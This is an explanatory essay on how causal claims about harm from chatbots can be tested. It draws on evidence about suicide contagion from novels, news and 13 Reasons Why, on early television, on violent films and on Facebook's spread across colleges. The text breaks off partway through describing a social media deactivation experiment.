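# What interactivity adds to harm from media, and how causal claims about chatbots can be tested

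## What it means to say that a medium caused harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which generate each reply from the conversation so far. A novel or a television broadcast is a passive medium, because its content stays the same whatever the reader or viewer says. Journalists, clinicians and families have reported delusions, emotional dependence and suicide among heavy chatbot users, and many of them hold the chatbot responsible. Others reply that troubled people seek chatbots out. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that the people in these reports may already have had vulnerabilities that drew them into intense chatbot use. The two sides can agree on everything that happened in a case and still disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm, because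 that depends on what would have happened without it.

### A causal effect is a comparison

A first-year student moves to a new city, makes few friends and talks to a chatbot from midnight until two on most nights. By December the student is lonelier than in September. To say that the chatbot caused this is to compare how lonely the student is in December with how lonely the student would have been without ever opening the app. The causal effect is the difference between the two. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, traces this idea to David Hume, who wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

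In the usual notation, Y(1) is the student's loneliness score in December with the chatbot and Y(0) is the score without it. The effect on this student is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both scores, because the student spends that December either with the chatbot or without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The student's September score is a poor substitute for Y(0), because between September and December the student also sat exams, had less daylight and perhaps fell out with a roommate.

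If a group of students who did not use the chatbot is similar enough to the users, its average outcome can stand in for the users' missing Y(0), and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect. However, an average effect of zero may mean that the chatbot affected no one, or that it helped half the students and hurt the other half equally. The exposure also needs a definition. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* makes a well-defined question about a stated population the first step of any causal study. "Chatbot use" is too vague for such a question because it covers both ten minutes of homework help and two hours of confiding personal problems.

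The stand-in group is where most of the trouble lies. The gap between users and non-users has two parts:

users' average − non-users' average = (average effect of the chatbot on the users) + (gap that would have existed anyway)

Suppose a survey finds that chatbot users average 55 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 45. This 10-point gap could appear whether the chatbot made users more or less lonely. If users would have averaged 52 without the chatbot, it made them 3 points lonelier, and the other 7 points of the gap would have existed anyway. If they would have averaged 58, it made them 3 points less lonely.

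### Four explanations for one gap

Gaps of this kind are easy to find. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, led by Jon-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University. About 34% had ever used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. Recent users were more likely than the others to report substantial symptoms of depression and anxiety. At least four explanations fit this difference, and the student's case can illustrate each.

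The first is an effect of the medium. The nightly conversations make the student sleep less or keep dwelling on old grievances, and the student ends up lonelier than they would have been that autumn without the chatbot.

The second is selection, where people already at higher risk choose the medium or use more of it. Suppose the student has had bouts of depression since school. People with that history may be more willing to try a companion app, and they are also more likely to have a bad first winter away from home, whether or not they use one.

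Under reverse causation, the outcome causes the use. The student opens the app on the nights when loneliness is worst, so heavy use is a sign of a bad night, just as taking painkillers is a sign of a headache.

Finally, the chatting and the loneliness may have a common cause. The student's room is an hour from campus, which leaves long empty evenings that the student fills with the chatbot, and also keeps the student away from other people. The distance can explain both, even if neither affects the other.

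The last three explanations overlap, and researchers often call all of them selection. Most important here, all three imply that deleting the app would leave the student just as lonely. But they should produce somewhat different patterns in data. With selection on a long-standing trait, the gap should exist before the first conversation. With reverse causation, distress should rise before use does. With a common cause, the gap should disappear when researchers compare equally isolated students, provided they have measured isolation well. All four explanations can also be true at once, each accounting for part of the gap.

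Allem's survey cannot separate them, and its definition of use makes a gap likely from the start. Its questions were about chatbots *for mental health support*, and people seldom look for support when they feel fine. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a study of young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning and exploration was associated with less of both. Emotional conversations may do harm that study sessions do not, or unhappy people may make different requests.

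Studies that follow the same people over time can at least show which change came first. The same review describes one on Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. That favours reverse causation or selection. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months and found more mixed results. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later drop in connection. It did predict more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Knowing which change came first also doesn't rule out a common cause. A break-up in March, for example,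 could lead someone to use a chatbot within days but not make them feel isolated until July.

The same doubts apply when users look better off. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with few human ties. The chatbots may have helped, or livelier and more curious isolated people may have been more likely to take up a new technology. The study surveyed a non-random sample at one point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as the American survey cannot establish harm.

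### Susceptibility is not selection

People often defend chatbots by saying that they harm only vulnerable people. In the Fox News article *Can AI chatbots trigger psychosis in vulnerable people?*, Knutsson (2026) reports a version of this defense from doctors, who say that the warnings do not mean chatbots cause psychosis, but that chatbots can reinforce distorted beliefs in people already at risk. Under the definition above, saying that chatbots reinforce these beliefs is a causal claim. If a belief would have faded without the chatbot and hardened with it, the chatbot was a cause of the hardening. This holds even if chatbots affect only vulnerable people, just as peanuts can harm people with an allergy even though they don't endanger anyone else.

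Susceptibility means that a real effect is larger in some people than in others. If selection is the whole explanation, there is no effect. For example, people who buy hearing aids hear worse than people who do not, but the hearing aids did not cause the difference. Suppose isolated students would score 60 for loneliness without a chatbot and sociable students would score 40. If selection is the whole explanation, these scores stay the same when the students start using one. If isolated students are susceptible, their score might rise to 65 while the sociable students' score stays at 40. The claim that only vulnerable people are harmed describes the second case, so anyone who makes it accepts that there is an effect.

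Susceptibility and selection are easy to confuse. In a single sentence, Nielsen and Osler suppose that chatbots may aggravate existing conditions (susceptibility) and that vulnerable people may seek out more intense conversations (selection). Both may well be true. If so, the people chatbots hurt most are also those who use them most, and comparing users with non-users mixes the harm from chatbots with problems the users already had. Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots could induce psychosis in people with no existing condition, one might expect many more clinical incidents, given how many people use them. This is evidence against a large effect on ordinary users, but much weaker evidence against an effect confined to a small group.

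*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, contains a similar ambiguity. It cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy use was associated with loneliness and emotional dependence, and says that the most isolated participants drove these outcomes. A reader could take this as evidence that chatbots hurt isolated people most, or that isolated people were already lonely and chatted a lot.

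Telling the two apart requires estimating the *effect* separately in vulnerable people and in everyone else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) partly does this. It split the participants who used a chatbot into a more and a less vulnerable group, based on mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism, and asked them on days 7, 14 and 21 how the daily task had affected them socially. The more vulnerable group did not report greater impacts (p = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference at least this large). This is some evidence against strong susceptibility over three weeks, but a non-significant difference does not establish that the two groups responded alike. The analysis also compared only chatbot users' reports of their own experience. A full test would compare each group with similar people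 who had no chatbot.

### Compared with what?

The effect of a chatbot is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it, and "without it" can mean several things. *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives two typical medical questions: whether a new drug lowers mortality compared with the current drug, and whether a device improves quality of life compared with not using it. Both kinds of question apply to chatbots. Because a chatbot's output is text that somebody else could read, we can also ask whether having the conversation affects people differently from only reading it.

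If the comparison is with *nothing*, the student's alternative is to lie awake. If it is with *the activity it replaces*, the alternative might be messaging a classmate, phoning a sister or sleeping. This second comparison includes displacement, the harm or benefit that arises because time goes to a medium instead of to other activities or people. If the comparison is with *the same words merely read*, the student lies in bed reading a printout of somebody else's conversation with the chatbot. Any remaining difference comes from taking part, and especially from contingent replies, which are responses whose content depends on what this user has just said.

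Whether the chatbot helps or harms can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the student would score 50 for loneliness with the chatbot, 54 lying awake, 45 messaging classmates and 50 reading the printout. The chatbot then reduces loneliness by 4 points compared with lying awake, increases it by 5 compared with messaging classmates, and makes no difference compared with reading the printout. The belief that chatbots are more dangerous *because they answer back* concerns the comparison with the printout. A parent deciding whether to take the phone away at midnight needs the comparison with lying awake.

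In a trial at the University of British Columbia, whether a chatbot appeared to help depended on the comparison and the outcome measured. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly paired fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, so for loneliness the chatbot was worse than a human peer and no better than a journal. But negative mood fell in both the chatbot and peer groups relative to journaling, according to Metko's summary of the trial for the newsletter BrainPost. Metko also mentions that the paired students met in person at the start, so part of the peers' advantage may come from that meeting, or from the prospect of a real friendship, rather than from the texts.

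Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people who were putting off a difficult conversation either rehearsed it with an AI or had an unrelated exchange with one. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the conversation. This is good evidence that such rehearsal helps, but it doesn't show whether a friend or a page of notes would have helped as much.

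### Random assignment and the size of an effect

The British Columbia trial assigned students to the chatbot at random, which is why its results can support causal claims. If students had chosen for themselves, the lonelier ones might have picked the AI friend. With random assignment, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, history of depression, distance from campus and every trait nobody measured. In the equation above, the gap that would have existed anyway averages out to zero, and what remains estimates the effect. R. A. Fisher developed the method in the 1920s and 1930s, and Austin Bradford Hill brought it into clinical medicine. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* credits it with precluding confounding, the mixing of an exposure's effect with differences that have other causes. A single random assignment can still put more of the lonely students in one group,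 but larger groups make that less likely, and statistical tests allow for it.

Random assignment is a good way to measure the average effect of a particular chatbot on a particular group of volunteers over the weeks of a study, compared with whatever the other volunteers were given to do. But no ethics board would let researchers assign people to conversations in the hope of producing a delusion, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that randomized trials are often infeasible for research on harm. Of the 36 articles on AI dependence in the review, 19 were correlational. The review also describes one experiment on problematic use, in which the manipulation had no significant effect but people who used chatbots of their own accord were at higher risk. This pattern would appear if people already at risk were more likely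 to choose to use chatbots, or if the harm took more use than the experiment brought about.

Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If loneliness scores have an SD of 10 points, a chatbot that raises them by 2 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 69th. Because the SD depends on who took part, the same 2-point rise is a larger effect in a sample whose scores vary less.

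Effect sizes also show what a trial could have missed. With 296 students in three roughly equal groups, a simple comparison of two groups' final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The finding "no better than journaling" is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot made one user in a hundred lonelier by 2 SD, a severe change, and did not affect the other ninety-nine, the average effect would be 0.02 SD. A trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

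## What novels, news reports and television have been shown to do

In 1774 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel about a young man who loves a woman promised to someone else and kills himself. It became a bestseller across Europe. Readers began wearing Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat, and some were rumoured to be imitating his suicide. Authorities in Leipzig, Copenhagen and Italy banned the book. If the rumour was true, a passive medium can do serious harm.

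The evidence that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* caused suicides is thin. It consists mostly of suicides in which somebody found a copy near the body or the dead person had mentioned the novel in a letter. A recent search of digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland returned 7,473 articles, but only 12 described particular deaths that the press linked to the book. Eight of those deaths were new to the research literature, but they were spread over the years from 1780 to 1903. Articles warning of an epidemic were much more common than articles about particular deaths. One writer remarked in 1783 that everybody had expected a wave of such deaths and that none had come.

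Nobody kept reliable suicide statistics at the time, so we can't check whether the total rose. People already in despair over love also had a reason to read about a man in the same state, so copies of the book would be found beside some bodies even if it caused no suicides.

### Phillips's test

The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1897 that imitation might influence a few people close to a suicide but could not change the national total of suicides. At most, he thought, it hastened deaths that would have happened anyway. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), Phillips tested this by checking official figures for a rise in suicides after newspaper stories about real suicides. He called such a rise the Werther effect.

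Phillips needed only monthly suicide totals and the dates of the stories. Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader, killed himself at the start of November 1965 after the press revealed his Jewish ancestry. The United States recorded 1,710 suicides that month. There were 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, and Phillips took their average, 1,652, as the number to expect without the story. This left an excess of 58 deaths. Using the same month in other years removes the effect of the seasons, and averaging the year before with the year after removes any steady trend.

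One such excess could easily be chance, because a monthly total near 1,650 can vary by 40 or more without any particular cause. But Phillips repeated the calculation for suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. The national total was higher than expected after 26 stories and lower after 7. If the stories made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 1,500 times.

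He then tested explanations in which the stories were not the cause. If people were grieving for the person who had died, the deaths of presidents should have had an even larger effect, but suicides rose after only five of eight presidential deaths, about what chance would produce. If some change in society was pushing up all suicides, including the ones that made the front page, the total should already have been higher in the month before a story, and it was not. Such a change also would not explain why the rise was larger when a story stayed on the front page of the *New York Daily News* for more days, or why it was concentrated where newspapers had carried the story.

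When another researcher later extended the list of front-page stories to 1977, only the suicides of celebrities preceded a significant rise in suicides. Phillips also reported that suicides in television soap operas led to real deaths. Any before-and-after comparison depends on knowing exactly when people were exposed, but he had taken the dates of the episodes from newspaper summaries, and 8 of the 13 dates were wrong. A more precise analysis found no link.

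Daily figures show the timing of an effect more precisely than monthly ones. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, found that American suicides rose after well-publicised stories on the evening television news and not before them, and that the effect probably lasted no more than ten days. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) covered 38 national broadcasts from 1973 to 1979. In the week after these broadcasts, 1,666 teenagers killed themselves, 7% more than the expected 1,555, or about three extra deaths per story. The increase was larger when more networks ran the story.

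In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) cite their own recent meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies of news reporting. Coverage of a celebrity's suicide was followed by 8–18% more suicides over the next one to two months. Studies found no increase when the famous person was widely seen as a villain. The content of a story therefore seems to matter, as well as how many people hear it.

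### Stories that may protect

Researchers use the term "Papageno effect" for a fall in suicides after stories about someone who comes through a crisis. The name comes from the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of another way out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'13 Reasons Why' and Media Effects on Suicide* cites an Austrian study that estimated 81 fewer suicides a year when news reports followed guidelines for responsible coverage. According to the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, a cluster of suicides among young people in the city in the 1980s followed press reports of such deaths, and the number dropped steeply once the reports stopped.

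Both examples suggest that changing coverage can save lives, but neither isolates the effect of protective stories. Guidelines also remove sensational reports, so deaths may have fallen only because those reports stopped. More direct support comes from studies in which people felt less suicidal after stories of coping. But those studies measured thoughts, and most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. The Papageno effect is plausible, but the number of deaths it prevents is much less certain than the rise in deaths after celebrity suicides.

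### The interrupted time series and *13 Reasons Why*

On March 31, 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who kills herself and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Mental health professionals warned that it would lead to imitation. The series became available across the United States at once, so researchers had no unexposed part of the country to use for comparison.

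Researchers often use an interrupted time series, which compares an outcome after an event with the level predicted from its earlier trend. Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, applied this method to American girls aged 10 to 19. National estimates put their emergency visits for self-harm at 9,450 in March 2017 and 10,460 in April, an increase of about 1,000. Estimating the show's effect also requires accounting for seasonal variation, because visits usually fall between March and April. In Felton's data, which go back to 2006, they rose in only one other year, 2013.

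So Felton fitted a forecasting model to the months before the release, allowing for both the long-term trend and the seasons, and used it to predict April. The prediction was about 9,163 visits. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual number and the predicted one:

10,460 − 9,163 = 1,297 extra visits, a rise of 14%

The 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 634 to 1,965. The actual April count is Y(1), and the forecast is an estimate of Y(0), which can't be observed. The exposure is the *release* of the series, which is broader than watching it. A girl who never saw an episode could still be affected by online posts about the series, or by a friend who had harmed herself.

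This reasoning fails if the model is wrong about what an ordinary April would have looked like, or if something else happened in the same month. Felton checks how wrong the model tends to be by using it to predict 61 months, one at a time, from before the series came out. The true number fell outside the 95% interval in seven of them, when about three would be normal, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. One of the seven was August 2014, when the actor Robin Williams killed himself. But the gap in April 2017 was larger than in any of the 61 months.

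Other patterns point to the series. Visits by teenage boys, and by men and women aged 40 to 65, stayed close to their forecasts. Girls' visits were high in April and May and back to normal by June, about when people stopped posting about the series. Felton also considered whether doctors who had heard of it had begun to record accidents as self-harm. That would have reduced the number of recorded accidental injuries, which did not fall. The weakest support came from difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change over the same period in another group. On that measure, April 2017 was at around the 95th percentile of earlier months, which is unusual but not unique. These results are good evidence of a temporary rise in self-harm among girls, though its size is less certain than the interval suggests. Fewer than 1% of visits for self-harm end in death.

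### The dispute over deaths

Felton's study was partly an attempt to resolve a puzzle about suicide deaths. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, had analysed monthly suicides in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate rose by 28.9% in April 2017 after allowing for trend and season (95% interval 9% to 53%). They found no significant change at ages 18 to 29 or 30 to 64. They also checked homicides, which respond to many of the same social conditions but should not respond to a drama about suicide, and found no change.

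They had predicted that the rise would be largest among girls, but it was 35% among boys and 15% among girls. The rise among girls was not statistically significant.

They used a second model to estimate 195 additional deaths between April and December, with a 95% interval of 168 to 222. That interval is too narrow. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, but the 195 is the difference between about 1,350 actual deaths and a forecast. Even with a perfect forecast, chance variation in the deaths would give a margin of about 70 either way. Only 58 of the 195 deaths fell in April. The other 137 came between May and December, mostly after public attention to the series had faded, which suggests that the forecast was too low for some other reason.

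In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) argued that an existing upward trend explained the apparent effect. Suicide among American males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which is too much to attribute to one television series. If a rate is climbing faster each year, a straight-line forecast will be too low every month, and the difference will look like an effect. Romer removed a curved trend from the boys' figures and tested April again. April was still high, but March, before the release, was just as high, and there was no significant rise over the three months after the release. He concluded that there was no good evidence of an effect on boys. Girls showed a small rise in April alone, which was not statistically significant but had the timing expected of a real effect.

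Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that both of their models had included a trend, and that Romer had reproduced their April rise. They added that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March, and that boys could identify with a male character who also attempts suicide. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) that their forecasting model could fit only straight-line trends. He also doubted that trailers could do as much harm as the series itself, since Google searches about suicide had not noticeably risen before April 6.

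Romer's argument about March is the stronger one. A cause already at work before the release could also explain the rise in April, and the trailers are a weak alternative explanation for March. But his method could understate the effect of the series, because he fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series did raise suicides, the extra deaths would have pulled the curve upwards and hidden part of the rise. Weekly figures, which Romer asked for, could show whether the March deaths came early in the month and whether the numbers fell before the release.

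A third study, by Niederkrotenthaler's team, got a different result. According to CSH, which had a researcher on the team, the study counted suicides among people aged 10 to 19 only from April to June, when people were tweeting about the series. It found 94 more than expected, a rise of 13%. This time the percentage increase was larger for girls.

| Analysis | Outcome | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
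| Bridge and colleagues | Suicides, ages 10–17, jump in April | up 35% (12% to 64%) | up 15% (−11% to 50%) |
| Romer | Same deaths, curved trend removed for boys | up in April, but equally up in March | small rise in April, not significant |
| CSH | Suicides, ages 10–19, April to June | up 12% | up almost 22% |
| Felton | Emergency visits for self-harm, ages 10–19, April | no clear change | up 14% (6.5% to 23%) |

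These results conflict less than they seem to. Before the release, about 36 girls aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month. A rise of 14%, the figure for emergency visits, would mean five more deaths, but chance alone can move a monthly count of that size by about 12 in either direction, so death statistics could not have detected the effect Felton found. Girls also harm themselves more often than boys but die by suicide less often, so an effect on girls should show up mainly in hospital records. In the analysis by Bridge and colleagues, the ranges for boys and girls overlap so much that there is no real evidence that boys reacted more strongly. The results do disagree about boys, and that disagreement depends on what would have happened to a rising trend without the release.

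The evidence for harm from fiction rests largely on one series, *13 Reasons Why*, so it is hard to say how far it applies to other fiction. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found 12 usable studies of fictional portrayals, six of them on deaths. Only two of those six had no more than a moderate risk of bias, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada. Their combined estimate was an 18% rise in deaths (95% interval 9% to 27%). Members of the review team had led both studies, and there were signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. Most of the older studies of television dramas found no rise in deaths, but they were weaker, and several of the programmes showed people surviving or getting help.

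### The arrival of television and the weekend's films

Suicide studies start from a particular kind of content. Economists have used natural experiments to ask broader questions. In these experiments, something other than users' choices changes their exposure, and that change can substitute for random assignment.

Television reached American cities at different times, mostly between the 1940s and the mid-1950s, and the federal regulator froze new station licences from 1948 to 1952. Some children therefore grew up with television while others of the same age did not, for reasons that had little to do with their parents. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) used this difference to test whether early viewing damages children's minds, using the scores of pupils who sat standardised tests in 1965.

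The cities that got television early tended to be bigger and richer, so simply comparing them with later ones would not isolate the effect of television. Suppose that one city got television in 1948 and another in 1954. In the first city, pupils born in 1950 and 1953 all had television throughout their preschool years. In the second, the older pupils had had television for two years by the age of six, and the younger ones for five. If television harms learning, the younger pupils should do worse, relative to the older ones, in the second city than in the first. This is difference-in-differences again, and it cancels out permanent differences between the cities.

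Gentzkow and Shapiro found that each extra year of preschool television raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations (SD). The estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect, but it ruled out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD a year. Over five years, the central estimate adds up to 0.1 SD, enough to move a child from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The gains were largest for children whose mothers had not finished high school and for those whose families mainly spoke a language other than English. For these children, television may have replaced activities that exposed them to less English. The result applies only to 1950s programmes and to test scores, so television could still have affected other things, such as sleep or friendships.

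The activity a medium replaces mattered even more in a study of violent films. In laboratory experiments, people often behave more aggressively just after watching violence, and researchers have made similar claims about violent video games. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) studied assaults that American police recorded between 1995 and 2004. Because of studios' release schedules, some weekends had a violent blockbuster and others had a family film. After adjusting for the season and other predictable differences between days, they tested whether assaults rose when more people went to see violent films.

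Dahl and DellaVigna found that for every million people who watched a violent film on a given day, assaults fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between six in the evening and midnight. The simplest reason is that people can't commit assaults elsewhere while they are in a cinema. Assaults fell even more between midnight and six in the morning, after the films were over, which Dahl and DellaVigna attribute partly to people having drunk less. They estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no rebound over the next three weeks, but their design could not measure effects over years.

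The fall in assaults was a benefit of displacement, since watching a film took the place of activities more likely to lead to violence. This worked partly through selection, because violent films attract young men, who commit many of the assaults. The laboratory findings may also be correct, because experiments compare a violent film with a calm one, while the crime figures compare an evening at a violent film with whatever its audience would otherwise have done.

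### Totals rarely show who was affected

Novels, news reports and television can't reply to people, but they can still change what people do, for better or worse. A death that follows long conversations with a chatbot is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the death depended on the chatbot's ability to reply, because the same words in a book might have had some of the same effect.

But nearly all of this evidence consists of population totals. Bridge and colleagues did not know who had watched the series, when, or whether they had discussed it with friends. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note the same gap in the studies they reviewed. A rise in the national count cannot show whether the extra deaths were among people who were already depressed, or even among people who had seen the programme.

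A total, like an average, also hides effects that cancel out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes a commentary by Florian Arendt and Romer that uses the Austrian figure of 81 lives saved a year. Responsible reporting may have protected 81 people and harmed no one, or protected 100 and harmed 19, and the total would be the same. Likewise, if the figure of 195 additional deaths were right, the first season could have caused more than 195 deaths and prevented some others. Nobody has shown that it prevented any, but the possibility is one reason an unchanged total is weak evidence that a story is harmless.

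National figures don't show who was affected, so researchers have to follow individuals to find out. Arendt, Romer and colleagues surveyed young adults before and after the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Viewers who stopped partway reported a greater risk of future suicide than people who watched all or none of it. Some of those who watched to the end reported less recent self-harm and fewer suicidal thoughts than people who had not watched. The series may have had both a Werther effect and a Papageno effect on the same audience. However, viewers chose whether to watch and when to stop, and someone who is getting worse may well switch off a series about suicide. National figures largely avoid this selection problem.

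## What social feeds have been shown to do

A social feed is the scrolling list of posts that Facebook, Instagram or TikTok shows each user. It falls between broadcasting and chatbots. Everyone who watched *13 Reasons Why* saw the same 13 episodes, but two people who open Instagram at the same moment see different posts, because the software ranks posts by what each person has watched, liked or followed. This is personalization by selection, because the software chooses among things other people have made and writes nothing itself. If a teenager searches for "how to lose weight fast", more dieting videos may appear in the feed, whereas a chatbot would write an answer. Social media users do get contingent replies, in comments and messages, but these usually come from other people.

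Most research on feeds compares heavy users with light users, so it can't easily separate the effects of feeds from differences in who chooses to use them heavily. Better evidence comes from the years when Facebook was spreading between colleges, and from experiments in which researchers paid people to leave.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in batches, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They collected arrival dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and combined them with a national student health survey with more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008.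 They built an index of poor mental health from questions about hopelessness, exhaustion, anxiety, treatment for depression and similar matters.

Their method was difference-in-differences, which also featured in the research on *13 Reasons Why* and early television. Suppose that 30% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 36% a year later. At a second college, which is still waiting for Facebook, the share goes from 20% to 24% over the same year. Comparing the two colleges at the end of the year would blame Facebook for a gap that existed before it arrived. Comparing the first college only with its own past would blame Facebook for anything that made students everywhere more depressed that year, such as a bad job market. Subtracting one college's change from the other's deals with both problems:

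(36 − 30) − (24 − 20) = 2 percentage points

This works only if the two shares would otherwise have risen by the same number of points, an assumption that economists call parallel trends.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 SD (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.15). They calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers all students at a college, including those who never joined. About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so if only non-members had suffered, the effect on them would have to be about 0.57 SD, which is implausibly large.

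### Longer exposure and social comparison

The harm appeared to grow with time. Mental health at colleges about to get Facebook had not clearly diverged from that at other colleges, but the gap widened over the semesters after it arrived. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students within the same college. In early 2006, for example, a final-year student at Harvard had had access for more than three semesters and a first-year student for only one. After allowing for the usual differences between year groups, students with longer access had worse mental health. Five semesters of access raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32%. These figures measure how long Facebook had been available to a student, not how many hours the student spent on it.

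The standard version of difference-in-differences can also underestimate an effect that grows over time. It compares colleges that have just gained Facebook with colleges still waiting for it and with colleges that already have it. If students at the colleges that already have it are still getting worse, subtracting their change removes part of the effect. Under newer methods, which leave out comparisons with those colleges, the estimated harm increased over time. Under the standard method, it stayed fairly flat.

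The effect was larger among students whose age, sex, race and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness, which is evidence of susceptibility rather than selection.

Braghieri and colleagues think the main mechanism was social comparison, in which students looked at classmates' profiles and felt their own lives compared badly. The effects were larger among students who lived off campus, did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, or were less well off. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not their beliefs about drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded whose profiles students looked at or how they felt afterwards. The researchers also tested whether Facebook had merely made students more willing to admit to mental illness. If it had, fewer students should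 have skipped the survey's sensitive questions, but the number of missing answers did not change.

### No feed, and very different colleges

The Facebook that these students joined had profiles and lists of friends but no content feed, as Eckles points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. It was closer to a searchable directory of classmates. The study is therefore relevant to today's feeds only if they encourage similar comparisons. Feeds might encourage more comparison, by showing users other people's best moments even when they aren't looking for them, or less, if most posts come from strangers.

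Eckles, who used to work for Facebook and Twitter, is also unconvinced by the comparison between colleges. Facebook reached Harvard and other elite universities first and many community colleges much later. Students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health than those at the latest, and the gap was about as large as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues estimate. The two imaginary colleges above show why this gap matters. Depression rose by 6 points at one and 4 at the other, a one-fifth increase at each. If the pressures of that year raised depression by a fifth everywhere, the first college would have reached 36% without Facebook. The estimated effect of 2 points would then come entirely from assuming that, without Facebook, depression would have risen by the same number of points at both colleges.

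The lack of divergence before Facebook arrived is somewhat reassuring, but Eckles notes that the estimates for those semesters are too imprecise to rule out substantial bias. The result is also statistically significant only when both the earliest and latest groups of colleges are included. Without the earliest group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD. Braghieri and colleagues told Eckles that students at the earliest colleges were at higher risk and had longer exposure, so leaving them out should lower the estimate even if the effect is real.

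The fall from 0.085 to 0.059 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't refute the study. But it makes the comparison between colleges weaker evidence than one might expect from 430,000 survey responses. The comparison of students within a college avoids this problem and also points to harm. Early Facebook probably worsened students' mental health somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

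### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop using a service for a time. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest one, run before the 2020 American presidential election in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for money. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. After the election, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

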